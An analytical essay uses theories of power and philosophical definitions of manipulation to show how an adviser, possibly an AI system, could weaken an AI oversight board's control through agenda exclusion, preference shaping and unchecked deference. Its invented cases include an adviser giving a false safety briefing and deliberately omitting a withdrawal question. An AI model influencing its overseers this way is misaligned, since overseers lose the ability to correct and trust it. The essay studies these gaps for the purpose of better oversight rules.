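# Agenda exclusion and preference shaping: forms of power over overseers that definitions of manipulation can miss

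## Three views of power and the problem of influence over overseers

Political theorists commonly distinguish three faces of power. The first is winning an open decision against people who wanted something else, the second is keeping an issue from being decided at all, and the third is shaping what people believe and want so that they don't object. The distinction grew out of an argument among American political scientists and sociologists, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, about who really ran American cities. It applies just as well to overseers, which are people or bodies with authority to approve, correct or stop what another party does, such as medicines regulators or bank supervisors.

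Rules that protect overseers usually forbid others from manipulating them. If the definition of manipulation requires a falsehood or a hidden purpose, a party can gain a good deal of control over an overseer without breaking the rules, by saying true things openly.

Some rules are worded more broadly than a ban on manipulation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. One of these, in Anthropic's summary, is that Claude should not undermine humans' ability to oversee and correct it. This wording refers to an ability rather than a technique, so it may cover more kinds of influence. But somebody still has to decide whether a given influence undermines that ability, for example leaving a question off an agenda, or being so useful that people stop checking the work. The writers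 on city politics faced a similar problem in deciding what counts as power when nobody has lost a vote.

In a hypothetical example, a seven-member board decides whether an AI developer may release its systems. An adviser drafts the board's agenda, summarises the evidence and usually recommends a decision. The adviser may be a person, an office or an AI system.

### The community power debate

The argument began with two books that described rule by a small elite, the sociologist Floyd Hunter's 1953 study of Atlanta's leaders and C. Wright Mills's 1956 book about the whole United States. According to *Power* (Lukes, 2005), the political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1958 that neither of them had examined a series of actual decisions. Dahl thought that anyone who claims a ruling elite exists should identify a definite group, find a fair sample of important decisions on which that group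 and its likely rivals wanted different things, and show that the group regularly got its way.

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) defined the power of one party, A, over another, B, as how far A can get B to act differently from how B would have acted without A. He gave the example of a man who stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, and most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them. A policeman who makes cars turn at a junction where most of them normally go straight ahead does have power over the drivers. So a claim about power always involves comparing what B did with what B would have done without A. Much of the later disagreement is about how to establish this unobserved counterfactual.

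In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl applied his approach to New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people. He studied decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations for office. For each decision, he identified who had proposed the alternative that the city adopted, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposals had failed. He counted these as individual successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Only a few people had much direct influence, but they were not the same people in each area. Dahl concluded that New Haven had a pluralist system, with many sets of leaders drawing on different resources. He rejected the idea that business leaders secretly ran the city, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens he and his assistants interviewed had hinted at it.

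Lukes later called this the one-dimensional view of power. On this view, power means prevailing in decisions on which people openly disagree, and the evidence for it is a record of proposals, vetoes and outcomes. A researcher using this view to study the invented board would list its decisions on releases, find out what each member, the developer and the adviser had wanted, and count how often each got it.

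The method's great merit is that it can prove its user wrong, but its result depends on which decisions are counted, as New Haven's schools show. Dahl examined eight decisions on education, among them an eye-testing programme and money for school libraries, and found no business leaders taking part. But school spending was controlled by a Board of Finance appointed by the mayor, and Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, reports that its members came overwhelmingly from business. The board recommended a tax rate that the elected aldermen could raise but not lower, and budget estimates that they could cut but not increase. Dahl's eight decisions left out these choices, which limited what the schools could spend. Domhoff also argues, using archives that Dahl ignored or could not see, that business and Yale were the main force behind redevelopment. That is a much larger claim,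 from a sociologist whose other work also finds business elites in charge, and the point about the schools does not depend on it.

### Issues that never reach a decision

Within a year, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962) made the general objection that A can also act against B by sustaining values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public view. They borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider to describe the values, routines and rules of an organization that regularly favour some issues and groups over others. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues.

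On this two-dimensional view, the evidence of power includes grievances that never became issues and whatever stopped them from becoming issues. The grievances may be open or covert, but somebody must have them. Bachrach and Baratz held in their later book *Power and Poverty* that a researcher who finds no conflict of any kind must presume that people agree. They added that whether such agreement is genuine is perhaps a question for a philosopher. A researcher studying the invented board would therefore ask the staff, outside scientists and dissatisfied members what they had wanted the board to consider and where their requests were stopped.

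One of their examples from New Haven shows that the same evidence can support opposite conclusions about power. The Citizens Action Commission, an advisory committee on redevelopment that included many business leaders, neither initiated nor vetoed any of Mayor Richard Lee's proposals. Dahl concluded that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might equally have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would object to. Dahl himself had remarked on Lee's skill in judging what the commission would accept. The commission's inaction fits both readings, and a longer list of decisions would not show which is right.

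Winning does not by itself show that an actor has power. Bachrach and Baratz observed that a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like could have a perfect record of success without having power over Congress.

In the typology from their later book, which Lukes sets out, Bachrach and Baratz treat manipulation as only one of five ways of securing compliance, along with coercion, influence, authority and force. Manipulation occurs when the person who complies does not recognise where the demand came from or exactly what it is. This is one of several definitions of manipulation. A rule that bans manipulation in this sense would not cover an adviser whom board members obey because they find the advice reasonable. Whether a rule should cover that adviser is a separate question.

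### Wants as an effect of power

Steven Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz had stopped too early. In a short 1974 book, reissued in 2005 with two new chapters, he asked why power should require visible conflict. A party that can shape what others want to suit itself does not need to defeat them or keep their complaints off an agenda, because they will not complain. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, because they think it natural, or because they have come to value it. Lukes also gave more weight to institutions, arguing that an organization's routines can exclude an issue even though no individual decided to exclude it.

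Evidence for this three-dimensional view is hard to find because, by hypothesis, nobody objects. Lukes looks for a latent conflict, a contradiction between the interests of those who exercise power and the real interests of those they exclude. Real interests are what people would choose under relative autonomy, independently of the power in question, and he insists that evidence can support or refute claims about them. For the invented board, a researcher would need evidence of what the members would want without the influence, perhaps from their views before they joined or from a comparable board elsewhere. This extends Dahl's counterfactual from what people do to what they want, which is harder to establish.

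In the 2005 edition, Lukes also corrects parts of his earlier argument. He had defined exercising power over someone as affecting them against their interests. He now says this was a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because one can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. Domination, his real subject, is only one kind of power. He also concedes that he had treated each party as having a single set of interests, when each person has multiple interests that often conflict. The first correction matters most for oversight. An adviser may have great power over a board and use it entirely for the board's good, so showing that the adviser has power is not in itself grounds for complaint.

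### One concept or three

Baldwin (2021), in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that Dahl and his critics disagreed about method rather than about the concept of power. In his view, Dahl's 1957 definition was broad enough for all three faces, since someone who suppresses an issue or changes what people want also gets them to do what they would not otherwise do. Bachrach and Baratz never cited the 1957 article, and they attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. In the same book, Dahl wrote that leaders "do not merely respond to the preferences of constituents" but also shape them. Baldwin reports that Lukes grants that the 1957 definition includes the other two faces, but thinks it too broad to have guided the research in New Haven.

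Baldwin seems to be right about most of this. If so, the three faces are best understood as three places to look for evidence of one relation, and a single influence may well show up in more than one. But the 1957 article fits his account less well on two points that matter for overseers.

Dahl's original definition of power required A's action to come before B's response. But when people hold back because they expect a powerful party to resist, that party may not have acted at all. This is usually called anticipated reactions. Baldwin himself records that Dahl revised the definition in 1976 so that A's preferences could lead to the change in B's behaviour, and that Dahl thought this made anticipated reactions easier to take into account. The original definition therefore had a gap, or at least handled such cases awkwardly.

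The other concerns intent. Baldwin, who defends Dahl, holds that to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose, so accidental influence falls outside Dahl's definition. But Dahl says in the article containing that definition that his measure of power is independent of what A intends. Dahl's critics were closer to his text than Baldwin is. Bachrach and Baratz allowed that people may create barriers to an issue unconsciously, and Lukes allowed that a system may be biased without anyone intending it.

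### Six cases

In all six cases below, the invented board keeps its full legal authority, and its members vote as they think best. "The firm" is the developer whose systems they judge.

1. The adviser's briefing on a new system states that the system passed an outside safety test. In fact it failed.
2. Every paper that the adviser prepares is true. But one question, whether the board should be able to order the withdrawal of a system after its release, never appears on the agenda. The case leaves open whether the adviser omits it on purpose.
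3. Several members would like to require longer testing. They stay silent because they expect the firm, which is rich and well connected, to resist. The firm does nothing. It may not even know that anyone had the idea.
4. For years the firm runs training courses for board members and takes them on secondment, that is, on temporary postings inside the company. It openly declares every course and every posting. The members gradually come to share the firm's outlook on which risks are serious and how much delay they justify.
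5. The adviser is useful and has no wish to change anyone's mind. Each year the members defer to it a little more, until they adopt most of its recommendations without discussion.
6. The adviser presents an argument openly, with its premises and evidence, and the argument is sound. Members who had wanted quick releases now want slower ones.

Cases 1 and 6 are controls. Hardly anyone would want a rule that permitted the false briefing or prohibited the sound argument, so a test that gives either result probably needs new wording. People agree less about the other four. In both case 4 and case 6, the influence is open and changes what the members want, so anyone who wants to treat the two differently will have to name another feature that separates them.

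## What counts as manipulation, and what the definitions leave out

Whether a ban on manipulation would cover the four disputed cases depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about the definition. Until recently, few studied ordinary manipulation for its own sake. They mentioned it mainly when discussing consent to medical treatment, and later nudges, advertising and online platforms. Most of their definitions therefore describe one person influencing another's choice, and do not easily apply to a board with an agenda.

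### Five accounts

One family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) begins with the strictest version, on which a manipulative influence changes behaviour without passing through deliberation at all. The usual example is subliminal advertising as it is popularly, and probably inaccurately, imagined. This version is very narrow, because a woman whose friend makes her feel guilty or doubt her own judgement still deliberates about what to do, yet most people would call both tactics manipulative. A definition that covered every non-rational influence would include dressing well for a job interview. The philosopher Massimo Renzo takes a middle position, on which manipulators use their targets' reasoning and intentionally interfere with the targets' efforts to respond to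 the reasons they have.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. On this definition, lying is a special case of manipulation, and putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative too, but providing a nutrition label is not.

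Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to this account. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is too dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her trip. She may see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to hide a strategy, and argue that people who notice an influence can allow for it when they decide. Klenk objects that manipulation would then cease to exist as soon as its target noticed it. An adviser could then manipulate a trusting board but not a suspicious one by the same conduct, which seems a poor basis for a rule about what advisers may do.

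Trickery accounts define manipulation as trying to put someone in a faulty state of mind. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person has nothing to feel guilty about. Attention falls short if someone focuses too much on something that matters less to the choice at hand, which becomes important when the influence consists of leaving things out. Supporters of this approach disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or whether the influencer only has to think it is. Nagging is a problem for all of these accounts, because a teenager who nags for a new phone need not trick anybody. Noggle's 2025 version treats giving in to pressure as a separate kind of mistake, choosing against one's better judgement,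 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't yet clear that all manipulative pressure works this way.

Other writers treat pressure as manipulation, though most claim only that it is one form. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug he is not convinced he should take, because his doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. This pressure is more than persuasion but less than coercion. Manipulation can also happen without pressure, as when Iago drops a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

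Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. On this account, an action is manipulative if and only if it meets two conditions:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons that S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator does not have to want to mislead anyone or hide anything. Klenk at first called this attitude "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* now prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested lazy people rather than schemers.

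The encyclopedia gives no counterexample to this account, but an obvious worry is that the account is too broad. Klenk accepts that it covers parents who get small children to do things by whatever means work, and replies that manipulation is not wrong by definition. In Klenk's gloss, manipulators choose a method that they would have chosen even if it did not reveal the target's reasons. More oddly, this also seems to describe an adviser who gives the board a sound argument only because this board happens to respond to arguments.

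### Definitions for AI systems

Researchers on AI have borrowed from all of these accounts. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition. They describe four axes on which definitions differ, and a difficulty with each:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological states if doing so increases its reward in training. A recommender system might gain from making its users more predictable, for instance. But a system may never act on such an incentive, and it may also learn manipulative habits simply by imitating human text.
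- **Intent.** A system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as part of reasoning or planning towards an objective. Testing for this often requires access to the system's model of the world, which may be only implicit.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask them, but the question may itself prompt people to say that something changed them.
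- **Harm.** On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Comparing them with how they were at the start won't do, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers therefore estimate how preferences would have shifted naturally, without the system.

Measuring harm therefore depends on an unobserved counterfactual, as Dahl's definition of power does.

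The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, gives a shorter definition of manipulation, which it attributes to experts generally, as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence, and mentions that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight. Taken literally, "full" understanding is a very demanding standard, since few board members fully understand even an honest technical briefing.

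*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper treats manipulation as always harmful as a process, because it fails to respect people's ability to decide for themselves, whether or not the outcome is also bad for them.

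The experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro when it had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to it when it had the covert goal but no such instructions. A control group read information cards. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

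The cards in the control group also favoured one side, so the experiment measured what a conversation with the model added to one-sided information. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the conversation. But the effect of selecting the information, which is the one that matters for agendas, was already in the baseline, so the results cannot show how large it was.

Other recent definitions differ on whether manipulation must be covert. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with language models, requires influence to be strategic and covert, and includes concealing facts and creating information asymmetry among its forms. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) centres on a hidden goal that users never agreed to and would not think to look for. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises exploiting vulnerabilities in judgement, and treats covertness as common but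 not essential. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, focuses on whose interests the influence mainly serves, and its definition does not mention concealment. It warns that the risks are greatest in long relationships, where influence can accumulate.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. *Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act (European Commission website), adds that significant harm must be likely, and mentions serious effects on health or financial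 interests. A board's loss of independence is not among these examples, although the list doesn't appear to be exhaustive.

The European Commission issued guidelines on the prohibitions two days after they began to apply. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports that the guidelines split each prohibition into conditions that must all be met for it to apply.

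The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate, but the article also covers a distorting effect that was nobody's objective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate.

### The six cases

None of these works discusses the invented board, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions. The verdicts assume the adviser in case 1 knows the system failed its test, because an honest mistake would not meet any definition that requires an aim. For the AI Act, they also assume the adviser is an AI system. The table omits Carroll and colleagues because they do not specify which of their axes a definition needs.

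| Definition | 1. False briefing | 2. Missing question | 3. Silent members | 4. Courses and postings | 5. Growing deference | 6. Sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict version) | No | No | No | No | Arguable | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | If deliberate and hard to notice | No | If the firm plans the change and members can't easily see it | No | No |
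| Trickery | Yes | If deliberate | No | If the firm's outlook is faulty | No | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | If deliberate | No | If the firm does not care about giving reasons | No | Usually no |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | If deliberate | No | If the firm plans the change and members don't understand it | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | No | No |
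| EU AI Act | If significant harm is likely | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful | No |

The strict bypassing account and the pressure account both miss the false briefing, which any usable test should catch. The bypassing account does not apply because the members do reason about the briefing, although from a false premise, and the pressure account does not apply because nobody puts pressure on them. This is a good reason not to use either account as the only test, though, as noted, few defenders of the pressure account would want to use it that way.

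Whether the missing question counts as manipulation depends mostly on the adviser's purpose. If the adviser leaves out the power to withdraw systems so that the board will not take it up, three of the accounts could apply. Susser and colleagues require hidden influence, which this may well be, since an absence is hard to notice. They also require the adviser to exploit a weakness, perhaps the members' habit of treating the agenda as complete. Noggle's account fits because the adviser is directing the members' attention to less important matters. Klenk's fits because the omission gives them no reasons for neglecting the question, and the adviser does not care that it doesn't. But none of the three applies if the question is missing because the adviser copied last year's agenda, and they may not apply if the adviser sincerely thinks the question trivial. Google DeepMind's definition fits awkwardly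 even when the omission is deliberate, since every paper the board receives is true and the members can reason about all of them. For the AI Act to apply, a court would have to treat silence as a manipulative technique.

None of the definitions counts the silent members in case 3 as manipulated, because the firm has not done anything. Nothing is hidden from the members, who know exactly why they are keeping quiet and may be right that the firm would resist. The closest comparison is the patient who takes the drug to please the doctor, but that doctor had made their displeasure clear, while the firm may not even know that anyone wants longer testing.

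Case 4 is hard to classify. The firm declares every course and posting, but people can know that they attended a course without noticing how years of courses have changed their judgement. Susser and colleagues define covertness by awareness of the influence, so disclosing the events may not be enough to make the influence overt. But the members could probably discover it by comparing their present views with their old ones, and the definition also requires the firm to intend the change and exploit some weakness to bring it about. On a trickery account, the verdict depends on whether the firm's outlook on risk is mistaken, which is probably what the board and its critics disagree about. On Klenk's account, it depends on why the firm chose these methods. Postings count as manipulation if the firm offers them because people go easy on former colleagues, but courses designed to explain evidence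 don't.

The adviser in case 5 doesn't want to change anyone's mind, so most of the definitions don't count the case as manipulation. The strict bypassing account comes closest, since the members end up approving things without deliberation, but relying on an adviser with a good record can itself be a reasonable decision. If an AI adviser's training rewards it whenever the board accepts a recommendation, though, it has what Carroll and colleagues call an incentive to influence the members, even if nobody at the firm wants that. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on the same blog as Klenk's, extends the idea of influence to groups and automated systems whose effects are not accidental, whether or not they are intentional, which might well include a trained adviser. The AI Act's reference to effects might also cover such an adviser, if significant harm were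 likely and its techniques counted as purposefully manipulative.

### The conditions that exclude the disputed cases

All of the definitions exclude case 3 because they require someone to act, and loosening their other conditions would not include it. Case 5 and the accidental version of case 2 are excluded for lack of intent. Case 4 can be excluded on either of two grounds. The influence is not hidden if the members can see how the courses are affecting them, and their reasoning is not flawed if the outlook they acquire is defensible.

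Intent is probably the easiest of these conditions to relax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get what they want and are reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives and, without consciously intending to, manipulates them into feeling guilty. The encyclopedia also considers an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps those that increase sales. It may settle on designs that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that its designers manipulate if they took too little care to prevent this. Either answer might extend to an AI adviser in case 5, but neither obviously applies to a helpful human adviser.

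Dropping concealment and flawed reasoning as conditions for manipulation is riskier. A definition that required neither would count any influence that openly and deliberately changes what people want, including the sound argument in case 6. To count the courses but not the argument, a definition needs some other condition. Klenk proposes one based on the influencer's attitude to reasons, and *Responsible Personalisation* proposes one based on whose interests the influence serves. Both require evidence about motives or interests that a well-advised firm will not readily supply.

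### Wider uses of the word

Some definitions of manipulation may cover parts of the second and third faces of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that choosing which true information to present might be manipulative, both in advertising and in nudges that merely inform. *CogManip* explicitly lists the concealment of facts. On views like these, deliberately leaving an item off an agenda could count as manipulation.

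Some political scientists also apply the word "manipulation" to rules and procedures. William Riker's 1986 book *The Art of Political Manipulation* is about what he called heresthetic, or "structuring the world so you can win". The encyclopedia's examples are gerrymandering, strategic voting and poison pill amendments, which are meant to make a bill unacceptable. Deciding what a board gets to vote on fits the same description. Manipulating someone this way doesn't require deceiving them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to hospital. The psychiatrist there sees through the pretence, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The man tricks the officer, but he gets the psychiatrist to do what he wants by using the rules, without giving her any false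 beliefs.

Whether the psychiatrist's case is manipulation in the same sense is disputed. The philosopher Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word for certain changes in how a choice looks to the person making it, not changes to the options themselves. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that people speak of manipulating institutions and systems, but set that sense aside to focus on individual decisions. That is reasonable for a paper about online advertising, but a rule for oversight bodies that borrowed their definition would have the same limit and could miss agendas, which are one of the main things it should cover. Riker's usage would fix that, but it still presupposes someone trying to win, so it doesn't cover the members' silence in case 3 or the adviser's growing influence in case 5.

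Preference change also appears in many of the definitions. Carroll and colleagues name it under both incentives and covertness. When these definitions don't count an open change of preferences as manipulation, it is usually because they also require something else, such as concealment.

### Manipulation among the forms of power

Theorists of power also classified manipulation, but its place in their classifications changed. In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz distinguished the five relationships that reappear in their later book, and illustrated them with an imagined Southern town whose white residents respond in different ways to a court's desegregation order.

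- **Power**, in a narrow sense that Lukes later relabelled coercion, requires a conflict of values and a threat. Officials in the town comply because they fear a charge of contempt.
- **Force** is getting one's way despite noncompliance. The court jails an official who defies it.
- **Influence** changes what people do without a threat. Some residents think the order unreasonable but follow the people they most respect.
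- **Authority** exists when people comply because a command seems reasonable in terms of their own values. Moderates accept either the court's reasoning or its right to decide.
- **Manipulation** produces compliance without awareness. The mass of residents conform, and hardly notice that they are reversing their earlier stand.

Bachrach and Baratz classed manipulation under force, on the ground that a person being manipulated has no choice about what to do. That is a much stronger claim than most philosophers now make. They also wrote that manipulation, like power and force, involves a conflict of values, but their table four pages later lists it as involving none. Their example may explain this contradiction, because the residents' old views conflicted with the order, but the residents felt no conflict by the time they conformed. In case 4, members who have fully adopted the firm's outlook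 may still be manipulated when they vote as the firm would like, but only if manipulation does not require a conflict of values.

The same article uses the verb "manipulate" more loosely when it defines nondecision-making, which it says works "by manipulating the dominant community values, myths, and political institutions and procedures". Its authors, who made the second face of power famous, therefore described it from the beginning as a sort of manipulation, though not in the technical sense they went on to define.

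Their typology fits case 5 better, where the members' growing deference would count as authority. For Bachrach and Baratz, a commander can have authority without giving reasons, as long as good reasons are available and the other party recognises this. If the members wrongly think that the adviser could justify its recommendations, the authority is "false". If nobody checks the advice, real authority could become false without the members noticing. The typology fits the silent members in case 3 less well, because power in the narrow sense requires the threatened party to understand clearly what the other party wants. A footnote covers people who give way to what they think another party wants and later find that they misread that party's wishes, or that it never intended to punish them. It is unclear from case 3 whether the members have read the firm correctly.

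Lukes redrew this scheme in his 1974 essay. He sorts the ways people significantly affect one another by whether their interests conflict and whether the conflict is observable or latent. Manipulation is a form of power on the latent side, since it may leave nothing for an observer to see. Authority is a form of power only where interests conflict, so whether the deference in case 5 is power depends on whether the adviser's interests conflict with the board's. Lukes could not place rational persuasion. He was inclined to call it power, because it causes people to think what they would not otherwise think, but also inclined to deny this, because they accept the reasons for themselves. He saw no way to resolve the contradiction. Case 6 is therefore awkward for theories of power, although most definitions of manipulation classify it easily.

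The definitions omit less of the second and third faces of power than one might expect. Most of them, though not the strict bypassing and pressure accounts, can cover deliberate exclusion from the agenda if a rule applies them to procedures as well as conversations. Definitions that require concealment omit preference shaping that its targets can see and understand. Under the trickery and indifference accounts, whether preference shaping counts as manipulation depends on facts that are hard to establish. The clearest omissions are the members' silence in case 3 and their deference to a human adviser in case 5, where the board's behaviour changes although nobody has tried to change it.

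## How issues are kept from being decided

The second face of power covers cases in which an issue never comes to a vote. The board members who keep quiet about longer testing are one example, and the missing question about withdrawing systems may be another. Such cases leave little evidence, and in the 1960s and 1970s several political scientists doubted that anyone could study them at all. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as a nondecision.

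### Four points where a demand can stop

In *Power and Poverty*, as Lukes reports, Bachrach and Baratz define a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or defeats a challenge, whether "latent or manifest", to the values or interests of whoever makes it. A latent challenge is one that people might make but have not made yet. Defenders of existing arrangements can stop a demand for change at four points:

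1. before anyone voices it;
2. while it is still covert, so that the people who share it mention it only to one another;
3. before it reaches the body that could decide on it;
4. after the decision, when officials carry it out.

A member of the invented board who wants longer testing may never mention it, or may complain about short tests only to friends. If the member asks the adviser to put the issue on the agenda, the adviser may say the schedule is full. Or the board may vote for longer tests, and the staff may write the rule so loosely that nothing changes. A list of votes would still show that last case as a victory for the reformers.

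Demands stalled at several of these points in Gary, Indiana, a city that the United States Steel Corporation built around its largest mill. According to Greer's *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (1974), the mill emptied over 600 million gallons of water a day into Lake Michigan and the Grand Calumet River. Yet water pollution became a public issue in local politics only in 1967, when Richard Hatcher ran for mayor and promised an ordinance against it. Hatcher won, but City Hall did nothing, for which Greer gives several reasons, including a "tacit fear" of controversy with US Steel. In 1971 the city's new health commissioner asked the state's pollution board to test samples from the river. The board refused, saying that it tested only drinking water for local health departments. The commissioner then got a search warrant, took samples at the mill and sent them to a private laboratory,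 but neither the state nor the federal authorities acted on the results.

Official decisions also achieved little. Federal authorities gave US Steel until the end of 1968 to take significant action, then extended the deadline twice. In August 1970 the state board ordered the company to stop discharging inadequately treated wastewater, but a court sent the case back because the board had made serious errors, including keeping no transcript of its first hearing.

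Not all of this is evidence of hidden power. Gary drew its water from three miles out in the lake, and the current carried the mill's discharge towards Chicago, so the city's residents had less reason to complain. The court that sent back the order on water upheld a much stronger one on the mill's air pollution, and Greer attributes the water ruling to the board's poor case rather than to bias in the court. US Steel also fought the water order openly, by asking for a rehearing and then appealing, which belongs to the first face of power. Finding where a demand stalled does not show who or what stopped it.

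In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz distinguished nondecision-making from deciding not to act, because the prevailing values and rules can keep a grievance from becoming an issue without anyone deciding anything about it. They later defined a nondecision as a decision, which Lukes explains as a reply to critics who complained that a "non-event" cannot be verified. The new definition gave researchers something to look for. But it fitted badly with Bachrach and Baratz's continuing view that people can make nondecisions unawares, since, as Lukes remarks, an unconscious decision looks like a contradiction.

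### Mobilization of bias

The theory's idea that issues can be excluded without a decision came from Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Every organization needs some way to settle who may propose things, in what form, and which reasons count as good ones, and whatever it chooses will suit some proposals better than others. A mobilization of bias exists when this consistently favors some proposals over others, so one rejected proposal is not enough to show it.

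Suppose every item on the board's agenda must concern a developer's application. Whoever wrote this rule may only have wanted to keep meetings short, but it keeps withdrawals off an agenda that includes every release, because developers do not apply to have their own systems withdrawn. If the board also requires a full evidence paper with each proposal, a company with a large staff will find this much easier than an outside scientist. Neither rule mentions withdrawal, and the adviser could apply both with complete honesty.

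Bachrach and Baratz took an example from a 1958 study by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that people without professional training held most of the leading posts, and that by tradition the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. Bachrach and Baratz admit that the administrators made a decision when they chose silence, but nobody else had decided anything about their grievances. A custom of unanimity makes it hard to get any change that a few neighbours dislike.

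Bachrach and Baratz thought that a mobilization of bias often benefits a clear majority rather than a small elite, as opponents of the Vietnam War had found. It is not always objectionable, because no board can discuss everything. It is worrying for an overseer when it regularly excludes questions about the party under oversight, especially if the overseer cannot change the rules that produce it.

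Such a bias may be easiest to see when it begins to fail. Bachrach and Baratz expected that when an excluded issue reaches the agenda, its opponents will directly and consciously use the existing rules and values against it. They had in mind the demands of black Southerners in the early 1960s. An investigator might therefore learn more from the months after a long-neglected question first reaches the board than from years of quiet meetings.

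### Anticipated reactions

The Springdale administrators kept quiet because they could guess what would happen if they spoke. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Suppose, for example, that proposing longer testing takes work and loses a board member some goodwill, whether or not the proposal succeeds. The member will propose it only if the chance of success multiplied by the benefit outweighs the work and lost goodwill.

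Suppose each member values a proposal's success at 10 and the trouble of raising it at 2. A member who thinks the proposal has a 0.5 chance of success expects a benefit of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 2, and speaks. A member who expects the firm to resist may put the chance at only 0.15. The expected benefit is then 1.5, so the member stays silent. With these numbers, anyone who puts the chance below 0.2 will say nothing, even though the firm has not threatened anyone or expressed a view.

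The member's estimate of the chance of success may be wrong. If the real chance were 0.4, speaking would be worthwhile, but the member could find this out only by speaking. A reputation for power can therefore outlast the power that created it. Members may also stay silent because others do. Suppose three members want longer testing, and a proposal would have a 0.15 chance of success if one of them made it alone but 0.5 if all three made it together. If none of them knows what the others think, each may take the others' silence for lack of interest. An anonymous survey could then put the issue on the agenda without any change in the firm's power.

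Sometimes either of two parties would be enough to keep the member silent. Suppose there are two large firms, and the expected resistance of either would lower the chance from 0.5 to 0.15. If one firm were removed, the member would still say nothing. If power means making a difference to what someone does, neither firm seems to have any, and an investigator who asked only what would happen without one particular firm would clear both. Lukes handles such cases by separating two senses of exercising power. In the "effective" sense, a party's conduct changes the result. In the "operative" sense, its conduct would have been enough to produce the result, but something else would have been enough too.

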